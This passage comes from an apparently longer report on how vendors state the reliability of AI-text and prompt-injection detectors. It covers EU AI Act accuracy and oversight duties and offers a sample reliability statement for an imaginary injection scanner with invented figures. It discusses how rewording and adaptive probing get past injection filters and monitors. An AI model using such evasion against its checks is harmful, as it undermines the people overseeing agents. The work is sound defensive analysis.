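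His reason is that language models cannot separate instructions from data. Developers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile data, typed into a web form for example, runs as a database command, because databases can make that separation. He therefore expects some risk to remain whatever product a company buys, and suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate this risk.

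David C is also wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. This is a serious objection to relying on pattern rules such as OpenRouter's, but a weaker objection to using them as OpenRouter advises. He would put more effort into fixed limits on what the system can do, and into logs that could reveal an attacker's failed attempts before one succeeds.

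Buyers can apply the NCSC's advice in a minute by reading a product page, and it would rightly make them suspicious of Superagent's wording. But a vendor can satisfy it with modest language as well as with good evidence. Invariant Labs and OpenRouter would both pass, although neither gives buyers a way to compare its detector with others.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to state accuracy figures, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The instructions for use must give the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it (European Commission, *Article 15*). The Act's introduction urges providers to give this information clearly and without misleading statements (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*).

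Article 15 does not specify which measures count as relevant. A provider could declare an overall accuracy of 98.3%, as Workado did, and leave out the miss rate on the customer's kind of text. The warning against misleading statements in the Act's introduction would weigh against this, but the introduction to an EU law guides its interpretation and creates no duties. The Act requires the Commission to encourage common benchmarks and methods of measurement, which could eventually make selective reporting harder.

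Article 14 of the Act also deals with automation bias (current text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output. Awareness alone may not achieve much. Students whom Skitka taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong directions from an aid but were no better at noticing what it had missed.

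None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that would assess compliance.

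Even then, few of the detectors in this section are likely to fall under these rules. The list of high-risk uses includes systems for detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests (Media & Learning, 2026, presentation on AI in education). That might cover software that checks exam answers for AI-written text, but it is less clear that it covers software that checks homework. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples to help providers decide whether a system is high-risk.

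A general-purpose injection scanner does not obviously fit either route into the high-risk category. If a company put one inside a high-risk system, such as software that assesses students, the whole system would have to resist attempts to manipulate it, and the provider would have to declare the whole system's accuracy. Article 15 does not expressly require the provider to declare a separate miss rate for the scanner.

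### A complete reliability statement

Neither American nor European law provides a form for makers to fill in, so the table shows a possible statement for ExampleScan, an imaginary injection detector with invented results. The last column gives the failure each line is meant to prevent.

| Line | Text of the statement | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | ExampleScan 2.0 checks English text in web pages and emails before an agent reads it. It does not check images, attachments, other languages or the agent's actions. It marks these "not scanned". | Workado sold a model trained on research summaries to people who wrote marketing copy. |
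| Misses | It missed 24 of 400 attacks of known kinds (6%, 95% confidence interval 4% to 9%) and 80 of 200 new attacks by outside testers (40%, interval 33% to 47%). | Workado advertised a result from familiar text only, and Meta does not give its sample size. |
| Adaptive attack | A program that saw each verdict got past the detector in 46 of 50 scenarios (92%, interval 81% to 97%). It had up to 100 tries in each and needed a median of 20. | None of the four makers of injection detectors publishes such a result. |
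| False alarms | It flagged 60 of 20,000 ordinary pages (0.3%) and 30 of 500 harmless pages about computer security (6%). | A low average for Turnitin's detector could hide a high rate for some students. |
| Predictive value | If 1 page in 1,000 contains an attack, about one flag in six is correct. If 1 in 100,000 does, about one in 500 is. | Teachers had to work out for themselves how many of OpenAI's flags would be wrong. |
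| Silence | No flag means that the detector found nothing it recognised, not that a page is safe. If 1 page in 1,000 contains an attack, so does about 1 unflagged page in 2,500. | OpenAI's documentation for its injection judge does not explain what an unflagged action means. |
| Permitted uses | Use a flag to warn the agent, hold a page for review or keep a log. Do not remove an existing permission limit or human check because of this detector, or penalise anyone on the basis of a flag alone. | Instructors at Washington State brought cases with no evidence except a detector's result. |
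| Test date | We tested version 2.0 in November 2026 at its default threshold. These figures expire in May 2027 and do not apply to other thresholds. | Turnitin's detector went out of date at Alabama, and OpenAI's hit rates may not match its sample settings. |
| Withdrawal | We test 200 new attacks every three months. If more than half get through, or false alarms on ordinary pages exceed 1%, we will notify customers and withdraw the detector within 30 days. Replaced versions show a warning whenever they start. | OpenAI set no condition for withdrawal, and people still download Meta's first Prompt Guard. |

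The predictive values use the 40% miss rate for new attacks, because customers can't count on attackers to use old ones. If 100 of 100,000 pages contain an attack, the detector flags 60 of those 100 and about 300 harmless pages, so 60 of about 360 flags are correct. It leaves about 99,640 pages unflagged, and 40 of those contain an attack. A customer with a different base rate can repeat the calculation with the same error rates.

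The ban on removing human checks follows from the adaptive result. A detector with a 60% hit rate could not replace reviewers who caught 60% of attacks, because it would stop only 8% of attacks from adaptive attackers. By the earlier break-even formula, the reviewers would still have to catch about 57% of the attacks the detector missed to match their old record.

The limit for withdrawal is higher than the measured miss rate so that a detector that hasn't changed isn't withdrawn because of bad luck in one test. If the true miss rate stayed at 40%, the chance of the detector missing more than half of a sample of 200 would be less than 1%. A maker could choose a stricter limit, but would then need a larger sample to avoid withdrawing the product by mistake.

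Publishing all this tells attackers what to try. Many customers also won't read nine lines, so the maker could show the most important part beside each result, such as "English text scanned, two images not scanned, no known attack found".

The developer of a free tool may also lack the time and money for the tests. Such a developer could still complete every line by writing "not measured" wherever that is true, which would give users more information than a general warning that the detector makes mistakes.
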